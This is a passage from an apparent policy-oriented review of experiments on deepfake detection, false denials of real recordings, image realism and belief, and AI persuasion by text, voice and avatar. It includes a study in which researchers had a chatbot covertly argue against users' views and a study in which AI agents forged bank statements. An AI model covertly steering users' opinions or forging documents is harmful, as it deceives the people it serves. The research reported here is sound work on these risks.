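Groh and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on discernment across media. The five experiments had 2,215 recruited participants, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Most of the material came from 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. In the first experiment, an actor voiced the fakes and software altered the president's lips to match. Participants knew that half the speeches were fake and were told the right answer after each one. Later experiments used synthetic voices and gave no such help.

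| Groh and colleagues' experiments | Transcript | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: speeches judged correctly, fakes voiced by actors | 57% | 81% | 86% |
| Third: speeches judged correctly, fakes with synthetic voices | 58% | 65% | 74% |
| Fifth: fakes that aroused suspicion when nobody had asked about fakes | 7% | 13% | 32% |

The first row shows nearly the opposite of what the realism heuristic would lead us to expect about fakes. Participants caught 87 percent of the deepfake videos but did little better than guessing with transcripts. Readers of a transcript can only judge whether Trump or Biden would say such a thing, while viewers can also notice a wrong intonation or an odd mouth. Participants scored 64 percent even on silent video without subtitles, where they had no words to go on.

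A video therefore gives a faker more chances to make mistakes. If that explains the advantage, the advantage should shrink as fakes improve, and it did. In the second experiment, 302 people watched videos of the same fabricated speeches, some with an actor's voice and others with a synthetic one. They identified 83 percent of the videos with an actor's voice as fake, and 72 percent of those with a synthetic voice. In the third experiment, audio's lead over transcripts was 7 points, down from 24, and video's was 16, down from 29. The missing feedback may explain some of the decline in the third experiment. The comparison between voices doesn't have this problem, because the same people judged both kinds in the same session.

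In the fourth experiment, Groh and colleagues dubbed genuine footage of the presidents with an actor reading the same words. Seeing the footage raised the share of fake voices that people accepted as real from about 15 percent, when they heard only the audio, to about 25 percent. The realism heuristic predicts this increase, which appeared once the picture had no flaws to reveal the fake.

The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to ordinary life. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. About a third of the responses to deepfake videos expressed suspicion, compared with almost none of those to fake transcripts. People may doubt a video without saying so, but the video result suggests that they would do worse than the first experiment's 86 percent with a clip that simply appeared in their feed.

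People in the third experiment did not become warier when more of the speeches were fake, unlike the ideal viewer in Fallis's arithmetic. One group saw fabrications in 20 percent of cases and another in 80 percent, and neither was told the rate. The group that saw more fakes called speeches fake less often. It was about 7 points more accurate on genuine speeches and 6 points less accurate on fabricated ones. In the short run, at least over 20 speeches, the danger is therefore that people believe too much.

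### Current fakes

Groh and colleagues updated their fakes with 2023 software and used it on an easy case, a politician who is already speaking and facing the camera. Their figures measure how well people judged those fakes, and anyone can now make better ones.

In a Utah Valley University study, almost 60 percent of the people who saw a deepfake video said it was real, while participants recognised real videos as authentic only half the time, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If those rates held generally, a viewer's judgement would not help establish whether a video was genuine. The participants who were most confident in their judgement were three times as likely to be wrong. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, people were more confident about the videos they judged more accurately. Confidence may be a good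 guide to accuracy only when a video has visible flaws.

Reviews of the field agree that people are bad at detecting synthetic speech and video. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (November 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that listeners can't reliably identify synthetic speech even when they know that this is the task. It also finds that people often confuse real and fake videos, overrate their ability to tell them apart and rely on visual cues that don't distinguish them.

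However, newer image generators don't always produce fakes that are harder to spot. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports this result from a test of face images from five generators, ranging from older systems built only for faces to GPT-5. A general-purpose generator may give its faces a recognisable style that a specialised older one didn't. How hard fakes are to spot therefore depends on the particular generator, and a developer could measure this for its own product.

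Detection software may be strongest on text, the medium in which people in Groh and colleagues' experiments found fabrications hardest to spot. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reports how well existing detectors separated people from AI agents in live conversations. It uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it raises false alarms. The rate was 8 percent for the best text detector, 23 percent for the best audio detector and 33 percent for the best video detector. On this evidence, a platform would find AI text easiest to flag and AI video hardest. The comparison with people is imperfect because the software had to decide whether an AI had produced the words, which could be true even if it had, while the people had to decide whether a president had really said something. Most people in the live conversations quickly realised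 that they were talking to an agent, which suggests that a fake able to survive a few seconds in a feed may still fail when someone can question it.

If a video had no flaws, viewers could judge it only by the plausibility of its content. Readers of a transcript had only that to go on, and they were right 57 or 58 percent of the time. The fourth experiment also suggests that a flawless picture makes people more willing to accept what comes with it. This would make current video more deceptive than text, but none of these studies tested that by presenting the same false claim as text, audio and video from a 2026 generator. The Warren result is the best direct evidence that the medium makes no difference, but it comes from fakes that are six years old.

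### Doubt and denial

A fake can also leave people unsure. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment that showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. Some saw the whole video, which ends by revealing the trick, and others saw a version that stopped before the reveal. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 16 percent of all participants said yes and 33 percent said they didn't know. Cutting the reveal didn't measurably change how many people were deceived, but it raised the share who didn't know from about 28 percent to 35 or 37 percent, depending on the length of the clip. The people who were unsure then reported less trust in news on social media.

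That is some direct evidence for t, the damage that a fake does to everyone's use of recordings. It is weak evidence that video is special, because nobody in the experiment read the insult as text. The question may also have increased the doubt people reported, since a careful person might well say she doesn't know everything Obama has said in private.

Barari and colleagues found plenty of doubt about genuine recordings, which is useful to anyone the recordings embarrass. They showed participants feeds of eight videos, including a real leaked clip of Obama hinting to the Russian president about what he could do after an election. Half of Republicans thought the clip was authentic, but only a fifth of Democrats did. Partisans differed much less over the deepfakes. People seem to have used the possibility of fakery mainly as a reason to reject real footage they disliked.

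Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can exploit such doubt. Across five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. The politician then either stayed silent or issued a false denial written by the researchers. One type of denial stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

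In the two experiments that used both transcripts and video, both denials (blaming opponents and appealing to uncertainty) raised support for the politician after a transcript, by between 0.15 and 0.24 standard deviations. In the first, in February 2021, 44 percent of people who read only the transcript opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. Neither denial had a significant effect after a video in that experiment. When the researchers repeated it in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support after a video by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty still had no significant effect.

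Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. By 2022 only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent, and the second experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. They also admit that their wording may have favoured the denials of text. A politician denying a transcript only had to call the story false, while one denying a video had to claim it was a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

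With that caveat, Americans in 2021 and 2022 treated a video as better evidence than a transcript of the same words. Rini's argument depends on this, because recordings can keep speakers honest only if a speaker can't discredit them simply by denying them. Schiff and colleagues also note that if video is so convincing that guilty politicians gain little by denying it, innocent ones may gain little by denying a fake. A politician falsely accused of bribery in a written report can win back some support with a statement, but the same statement might do nothing against a convincing fake video. This would make H higher for the video even if both versions deceived the same number of people at first. This is an inference, because the experiments tested lies about genuine clips, not honest denials of fake ones.

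A more recent experiment suggests that video's protection against liars may be weakening. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed a German sample of 182 people real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated one politician's leadership at 4.4 out of 7 and the other's at 4.1 after the false claim, compared with about 3.0 for both after the apology. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think that the video had been manipulated.

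This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Schiff and colleagues compared denial with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. The apology may have lowered the ratings more than the denial raised them. People's belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of denial's total benefit. The German participants, mostly students, probably also had less background knowledge than American voters would, since the researchers deliberately chose American incidents that would be less familiar to them. Slurred speech is also easy to explain away, because somebody can produce it by slowing down a real recording, as happened to Kejriwal.

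Still, the participants did move towards calling a genuine video fake just because the person in it said it was, and outsiders can't always correct them. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* notes that experts have sometimes failed to reach a firm conclusion about disputed recordings and that detection software has proved unreliable. If false denials do start to work against video, they will affect the formula in two opposing ways. A falsely accused politician could discredit a fake more easily, which lowers H, but a guilty one could also discredit a genuine recording, and that damage belongs in t.

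## Experiments on how realistic an image or video looks

Comparisons between media can't settle whether realism should set the limit, because a video differs from a paragraph in many ways besides how real it looks. A realism-based limit assumes that a more realistic image convinces more people than a less realistic one of the same event. For example, a picture of a politician taking a bribe should convince more people if it could pass for a photograph than if the politician has six fingers.

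### Realistic pictures beside false headlines

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, looked for a difference of this kind among AI-made pictures. They took 20 pictures from a Reddit forum for the image generator Midjourney and wrote a false news headline to match each one, then added 20 true headlines with real photographs. The stories were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. The 212 American participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, then read its headline and rated how much evidence the picture gave for it. In a second round, they saw each pair again and rated how much they believed the headline. All ratings were on a scale from 0 to 10.

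Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of rated realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence strength. It did not vary with how surprising the picture was.

The second figure is a problem for setting limits by realism alone, because an image that looks like strong evidence can make up for quite poor rendering. Suppose people rate a flawless portrait of the politician 9 for realism and 1 as evidence of the bribe, and a clumsy picture of the envelope changing hands 4 for realism and 8 as evidence. Compared with the portrait, the clumsy picture loses 5 × 0.36 = 1.80 points on realism and gains 7 × 0.29 = 2.03 on evidence, so people would believe the false headline slightly more with the clumsy picture beside it.

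That sum depends on both figures being causal effects, which they may not be. Participants rated realism themselves, and nobody assigned them a more or less realistic version of the same scene. Someone who thinks a bear could plausibly wander into a supermarket may find the picture realistic and the headline believable for the same reason. The headline can't have influenced the realism ratings, because participants gave those before reading it. But they rated the evidence after reading it, so a person who already believed the headline could have overrated the picture as evidence for it. The figure for evidence is therefore less reliable than the one for realism.

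Guo and colleagues also excluded political and health stories, to keep people's existing attitudes from affecting the results. That was sensible for the experiment, but it leaves out the bribe and most of the fakes that worry regulators. Whether partisans believe a damaging picture of a politician may depend more on how much they dislike the politician than on how realistic the picture looks.

Everyone then saw the headlines again without the pictures, each marked true or false. Average belief in the false ones fell from 4.14 to 2.13. Neither realism nor evidence strength predicted how much belief remained or how well people remembered the corrections a week later. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a realistic fake deceives more people at first but is no harder to correct. However, the researchers corrected every falsehood for every participant, and a correction might not reach every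 voter if a fake picture of a politician taking a bribe spreads the night before an election.

Rating the pictures may have helped people doubt the false headlines. A separate group of 150 people who did not rate them believed the false headlines slightly more, at 4.41, and the true ones about as much. Prompting people to look closely at a picture might therefore help a little.

### When researchers control the realism

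*Visualizing pathogens* reports an experiment that varied realism, which is necessary to show that realism causes belief. It placed schematic and realistic pictures of pathogens beside written information. Participants found the realistic pictures more credible, but they didn't find the information beside them more credible. If the same were true of false accusations, a limit on realism would prevent little harm, because an accusation does its damage when people believe it. But the result may not apply to the picture of the envelope, which is supposed to prove the accusation, whereas a picture of a virus only illustrates the text next to it.

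Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, varied the look of a video in three experiments in 2023. They filmed an actor giving a lesson about viruses. In the first experiment, 333 Americans watched two minutes of it. About half saw the original, and the rest saw a version in which a semi-transparent copy of the picture drifted ahead of the original and then behind it. The copy made the video less clear and lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, though the actor's words were the same.

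The credibility score averaged how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" described the video. A viewer who notices a filter could reasonably rate the video as less "authentic" without doubting what the actor says about viruses. Some of the drop may therefore reflect how viewers judged the footage, not its content.

The effect was also inconsistent. In the second experiment, which used a fainter ghost image over the full seven-minute lesson, the distorted video scored 5.87, not significantly different from the untouched video's score. Delaying the sound by a second, so that it no longer matched the actor's lips, also made no significant difference compared with the untouched video.

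The third experiment used deepfakes. Wegmann and colleagues gave the presenter a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both, and only the version with both was significantly less credible than the original, at 5.64 against 6.18. Of the people who saw it, 54 percent said that somebody had digitally altered the video. So a fake that more than half of its audience suspected still scored well above the middle of the scale. (Of those who watched the genuine recording, 14 percent thought it was altered and 39 percent didn't know.)

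These experiments used a single clip, an unknown presenter and a neutral subject. More importantly, the lesson was true. Its claims about measles are just as accurate when a synthetic presenter makes them, so a viewer who spots the fake face loses little reason to believe them. But if a film of a bribe is synthetic, there may have been no bribe. Visible flaws should weaken a fake much more when its whole value is as evidence, although neither experiment tested this.

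### Scoring realism

A developer who wants to limit realistic outputs also needs a way to measure realism. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) proposes asking people whether an image is real or AI-generated, rather than whether it looks photorealistic. The more often people mistake an AI-generated image for a real one, the more photorealistic it is by this measure. Some laws already depend on a similar question, whether a person would take the output as authentic.

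Outside photography, realism has to be measured by whether people take the output for a record of something, rather than whether they can tell that a machine made it. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) found that people on average don't tell AI-generated content from human-made content reliably better than chance, and that they do worse with text than with images. If realism meant being hard to identify as AI-generated, an ordinary AI-written paragraph would count as highly realistic, though nobody would mistake it for a recording.

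Even for photographs, how often people spot a fake depends heavily on the generator. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They had six generators imitate each photograph from the same written description, and 136 people without special training judged a sample. The participants caught 93 percent of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but did no better than guessing on those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image (48.5 percent) and Flux-2-Max (51 percent).

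Under a realism limit, a company with a weak generator could grant requests that a company with a strong one would have to refuse. That makes some sense, since the weak generator's fakes deceive fewer people. But as generators improve, the limit will cover more outputs, until it covers nearly everything in a photographic style. It will then amount to a medium limit with an exemption for cartoons and other obvious artwork.

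American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* reports that people rated pictures they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the pictures were real or fake. The effect was stronger among people who were generally sceptical. A credibility score from a first viewing may therefore be too low for a picture that people later see repeatedly on a social network.

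### Fake receipts, notices and screenshots

A fake image can be convincing without showing an event. A forged notice that an exam has moved to Friday, for example, is convincing because it looks like a notice and has the false claim written on it. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "synthetic credibility" and attributes it partly to a format that people associate with authority, such as a news page or an invoice, and partly to signs that ordinary people have handled the image, such as the shadow at the edge of a scan or the glare on a photographed screen.

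Yang and colleagues built a collection of 600 fake images and asked 20 university students to judge 100 of them, mixed with 100 real ones. Individually, the students caught 60 percent of the fakes but called 36 percent of the real images fake. Groups of five, deciding by majority vote, caught 63 percent of the fakes and called 27 percent of the real images fake. The experiment tested how well people detect fakes when they are looking for them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how credible ordinary users would find each image.

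Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, put 1,000 false claims into ten formats, including newspaper pages, phone alerts, chat records and textbook pages. For each claim and format, they scored several generated images on how well they showed the claim and how credible they looked, then kept the best one, with five people choosing between ties. The images they kept therefore probably look more credible than a typical first attempt. The scores also don't measure what ordinary users would believe, because someone can think a newspaper page looks credible and still doubt the story on it.

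Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment were least accurate at judging receipts, mainly because they rejected 51 percent of the real ones. They accepted only 29 percent of the fake receipts. Fake photographs of damaged electronics fooled them more often. They accepted 43 percent of those fakes and rejected 31 percent of the real photographs.

A likely reason, offered in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), is that people look at faces all day and notice when one is slightly wrong, but they rarely study documents closely, so they don't know what a bad one looks like. Participants who know that some of the receipts are fake, but can't tell which, may reject a lot of them. A clerk who has had no such warning also can't tell which are fake, and may accept most of them.

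Professionals may not get much more from a document's appearance. Ren, Shen and colleagues, who publish under the name of the company Scam.ai, had AI agents edit 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips, tax forms and similar documents (*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, 2026). The agents changed names, addresses and account numbers but left the layout and sums of money alone. Three experienced loan reviewers then checked the 134 resulting files without knowing that anything was wrong with them. The reviewers pointed to something the agents had changed in only 14 of their 132 judgements.

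All 14 concerned numbers that didn't match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The reviewers also complained about transactions that looked cropped and backgrounds that looked uneven, but the genuine statements had the same features. In the 31 files without contradictory numbers, they found no sign of the forgery. Three reviewers are far too few to establish a detection rate, and none had untouched files for comparison. Still, the reviewers caught forgeries through inconsistent numbers rather than appearance. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for AI-generated receipts, where 30 people were good at seeing visual artefacts but poor at picking out the fakes.

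Practitioners disagree about how serious a problem AI-generated receipts are. An accountant quoted by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, says he has yet to see one that would fool him. Schneier's *Faking Receipts with AI* quotes a *Financial Times* report that most are too convincing for human reviewers to detect. The accountant's experience is weak evidence because he wouldn't know if a fake receipt had fooled him.

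### Picture or text?

The forged loan documents were PDFs, which are mostly text. If an applicant sent in a photograph of one instead, it would be an image with the same words and the same chance of fooling the lender. Limits based on medium would have to treat the two differently or make an exception for pictures of text.

Limits based on realism also have problems. A screenshot could pass for a recording because it is presented as a record of what was on a screen, and so could a photograph of a notice on a wall. A PDF couldn't, although it serves the same purpose. A developer could widen the test to cover anything that might pass for a genuine record, as Cohen and Meskin's account suggests, but the limit would then no longer measure photographic quality, and it would also cover a plain email that appears to come from a bank.

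The fake exam notice needs both its wording and its seal and layout to deceive, because the wording alone is a sentence anybody could have typed and the rest is only a sheet of paper with a seal on it. A developer should therefore give less weight to how good the notice looks than to whether the system would write this false claim as text, and whether it would produce this institution's letterhead or this app's interface for this user.

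People can often check whether a document is real, which is harder to do with a picture of an event. Accounting staff can compare a screenshot of a bank transfer with the ledger, and the recipient of a notice can ask the institution that supposedly sent it, but there is no similar record of what happened in a politician's office. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends that the rigour of the check should match the decision at stake. Where checking is routine, p should be lower for a fake document than its appearance suggests. This reduction shouldn't apply where people act on a screenshot at once, as they might with an emergency alert.

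### Photographs that prove nothing

A flawless portrait of a politician is almost worthless as evidence that the politician took a bribe, but it might still make a false headline about the bribe more believable. Psychologists reported in 2012 that photographs can make claims feel truer even when they prove nothing, an effect they called "truthiness". *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes one of their experiments, in which people judged trivia statements such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". People called the statements true more often when they came with a picture, in this case one of macadamia nuts. In another of the 2012 experiments, a photograph of a little-known celebrity made one group more inclined to accept that the person was alive, and a second group more inclined to accept that the same person was dead. *The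 effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that the effect was still there 48 hours later.

Realism is probably not why photographs make claims more believable. The original researchers replaced the celebrity photographs with a few written details about the person's appearance and occupation, and these had a similar effect. They think any related detail makes a claim easier to imagine or think about, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If they are right, a drawing might also make a claim more believable.

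The effect also depends on whether the other claims people see have photographs. Nash, Lindsay and colleagues, in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, found that it disappeared when each person saw only claims with related photographs or only claims without photographs. It appeared when people saw a mix of both, as they do in a social media feed. In one of their designs, unrelated photographs made claims seem less true. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, also describe conditions in which photographs can reduce belief when people make comparative judgements.

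This is a weak argument for a very strict realism limit. Even an innocent portrait of the politician can lend support to a lie, but refusing to generate it would prevent hardly any of that harm, because a genuine photograph would have the same effect. People who spread misinformation have long relied on genuine pictures. *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, a study of misinformation about COVID-19, found that 35 percent of the items used an unedited image or clip with a false description, while about 10 percent used manipulated ones. In Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta gives the example of a real photograph of a fire in the Amazon with a caption placing it in Los Angeles.

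The p in the formula should therefore include only the harm that would not have happened anyway. For a portrait of a well-known politician, however realistic, that harm is close to zero, because the person with the false headline would otherwise download a press photograph. For the picture of the envelope, it may be most of the harm, because no genuine photograph of the bribe exists. A developer that refused every photorealistic picture of a politician would lose the benefit of all the harmless ones.

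## Experiments on persuasion and distress

The experiments on false claims and on realism measured whether people believed that something had happened. Persuasion needs separate evidence, because an essay that nobody would mistake for a recording can still change someone's mind about a politician's housing policy. The strongest evidence of AI's ability to persuade comes from typed conversation, the least realistic medium.

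### How far typed conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by typed chat with an AI or human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

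The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, professional canvassers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

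| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but chance could explain the improvement.

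Limiting the AI's speed and message length narrowed its lead over the human debaters much more than training the humans did. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

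The likely explanation is how much information the AI delivered. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive they were. That is a correlation, and slowing the AI also changed the length and pace of its messages. But participants' ratings fit the explanation. They scored the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned, and only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable and understanding it was.

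They also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like, even though it was less persuasive. We'd expect the opposite if people were persuaded by how human the AI seemed. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label might stop a video from deceiving people, but it probably does little to make a chatbot's arguments less persuasive.

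The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone who wanted to turn voters against the politician in the bribe example could therefore have a chatbot mention a dozen invented payments, with dates and amounts, instead of using the photograph of the envelope.

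Persuasion can help people, as when a chatbot uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a mistake. That benefit counts towards B in the formula for refusing. The developer needs to know whether the claims are true and what the user plans to do with them, neither of which depends on the medium.

### Why this favours text

People can read a message faster than someone can say it, and they can skim or reread it. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary 150 words a minute.

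A rough calculation suggests how much persuasion an AI might lose by speaking. Over about 6.5 turns, the unrestricted AI wrote some 1,900 words, or one checkable claim every 52 words. Suppose a voice model talks for half of a 14-minute conversation, which was the median length in the experiments. It gets through 1,050 words and about 20 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so what matters is the ratio. Going from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. Going from 37 to 20 should then cost it:

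**4.2 × ln(37/20) / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.3 points**

The unrestricted AI's total effect was about 14 points, so the voice model would keep most of it. This assumes that the voice adds nothing, such as warmth or authority, and that spoken sentences contain as many claims as written ones, which may not be true. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, compared 957 spoken and typed debates between students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive, but the speakers also explored a wider range of ideas. The study did not measure whether the AI changed their minds.

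Switching from text to speech would probably reduce the AI's lead over people more than it would reduce the AI's own effect. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds produces 34 a minute and could say more than four times as many, so some of the AI's lead came from people's slow typing. How much a smaller lead matters to a developer depends on what the user would do without the AI. A campaign that would have hired canvassers gains only the difference between their effect and the AI's, while one that couldn't afford canvassers gains the AI's whole effect.

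Even within text, the form of the output makes a large difference to how persuasive it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model with GPT-4o, and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A single harm threshold for text would treat fixed messages and conversations alike.

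In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 19,145 people, text chatbots were also more persuasive than political video advertisements. In the immigration part of the experiment, for example, the video was a human advocate speaking for 30 to 60 seconds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the medium, because the chatbots could also respond to people and said different things. But it does show that a developer who assumed video was more persuasive, and monitored only video, would overlook the more persuasive product.

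### Paid participants and fading effects

All of these experiments paid people to take part, and few people outside a survey will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's argument for a policy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

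The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the subject often didn't come up. By the end, 40 percent of the covert group had never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service to encourage it.

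The probability of persuasion is therefore low when someone asks an assistant for help with a holiday and much higher when a user asks for a chatbot to argue with voters. A tiny average shift in opinion could still matter if a company caused it across a billion users. But that danger comes from whoever controls the chatbot, and a rule about which individual outputs to refuse would not stop them.

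The effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. H depends heavily on timing, because a shift that mostly disappears by the following year can still decide a vote held the next morning.

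Changing what people do may take different methods from changing what they think. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to take actions such as signing a petition. If text persuades mainly by delivering information, its advantage over speech may not extend to behaviour.

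However, typed conversation can change behaviour. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve rather than argue about an issue. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

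### The same AI as text, voice and avatar

Hardly any studies have given the same AI speaker to different groups in different media, so we still largely don't know what a voice or a face adds to persuasion. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) did so in *Future You*, with 92 Americans who each talked with an AI for 7 to 10 minutes. For three of the four groups, the AI played a version of the participant 30 years older, with a life story built from the participant's own answers. One group typed to this future self, another heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third also saw an aged version of their own face move as it spoke. The fourth group talked to a neutral synthetic voice.

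Participants who interacted with AI versions of their future selves felt more connected to the future than those who talked to the neutral voice. The gain was 0.60 points for text, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.76 for voice, but the differences between the three weren't significant. Ratings of how persuasive the AI was didn't differ significantly either.

This is very weak evidence that the medium makes no difference to persuasion. Each group had only 23 people, so the experiment was likely to detect a difference between two groups only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved people by less than half that. The researchers would probably have missed the difference even if an avatar had been twice as persuasive as text. The persuasion score was also the participants' own opinion of the AI, and it didn't even distinguish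 the future selves from the neutral voice.

The avatar didn't seem more real than the text. Average realism ratings were 5.71 for text, 5.55 for voice and 5.41 for the avatar, which are too close together to rank. The medium also affected what people talked about. Careers and business made up 53 percent of the typed messages, while the avatar group talked more about the meaning of life and hopes for the future. Any experiment that lets people talk freely will have trouble comparing media, because the groups end up having different conversations.

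OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o in both text and voice in 2024, and its voice tests had far more participants than *Future You*. By thresholds it had set in advance, it rated text just inside "medium" risk and voice "low". These ratings don't establish that text is more persuasive, because OpenAI tested the two in different ways. For text, it compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and measured opinions on political topics. The AI did better in three cases out of twelve and no better overall. For voice, it compared the AI with human speakers, and asked more than 3,800 people which party they would support. AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the effects of both the AI clips and the AI conversations had almost disappeared.

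People are usually more attached to a political party than to an opinion about one policy, so the voice AI may have had the harder test. Models have also changed a great deal since 2024, and text-based AI now beats champion debaters. We can therefore infer little about current voice models from an AI that was less persuasive than an ordinary human speaker then.

No larger experiment seems to have settled the question since. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week trial in which using a chatbot by voice rather than text made no significant difference to people's loneliness or to how much they socialised. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day, either by text or with a neutral or expressive voice. Loneliness is a different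 outcome from persuasion, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more human voice has more power over people.

The current evidence on persuasion does not justify treating a voice or an avatar more strictly than a typed conversation. If anything, developers should worry that text chatbots get too little attention because they look harmless.

### Graphic news and content moderators

OpenAI treated speech more strictly than text in one respect. It blocked requests for erotic or violent speech from GPT-4o because it thought speech might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text, but it gave no evidence for this. The idea is plausible, and most people would probably expect the same of pictures, but far more studies have examined the effects of graphic images than have compared those effects with the effects of words.

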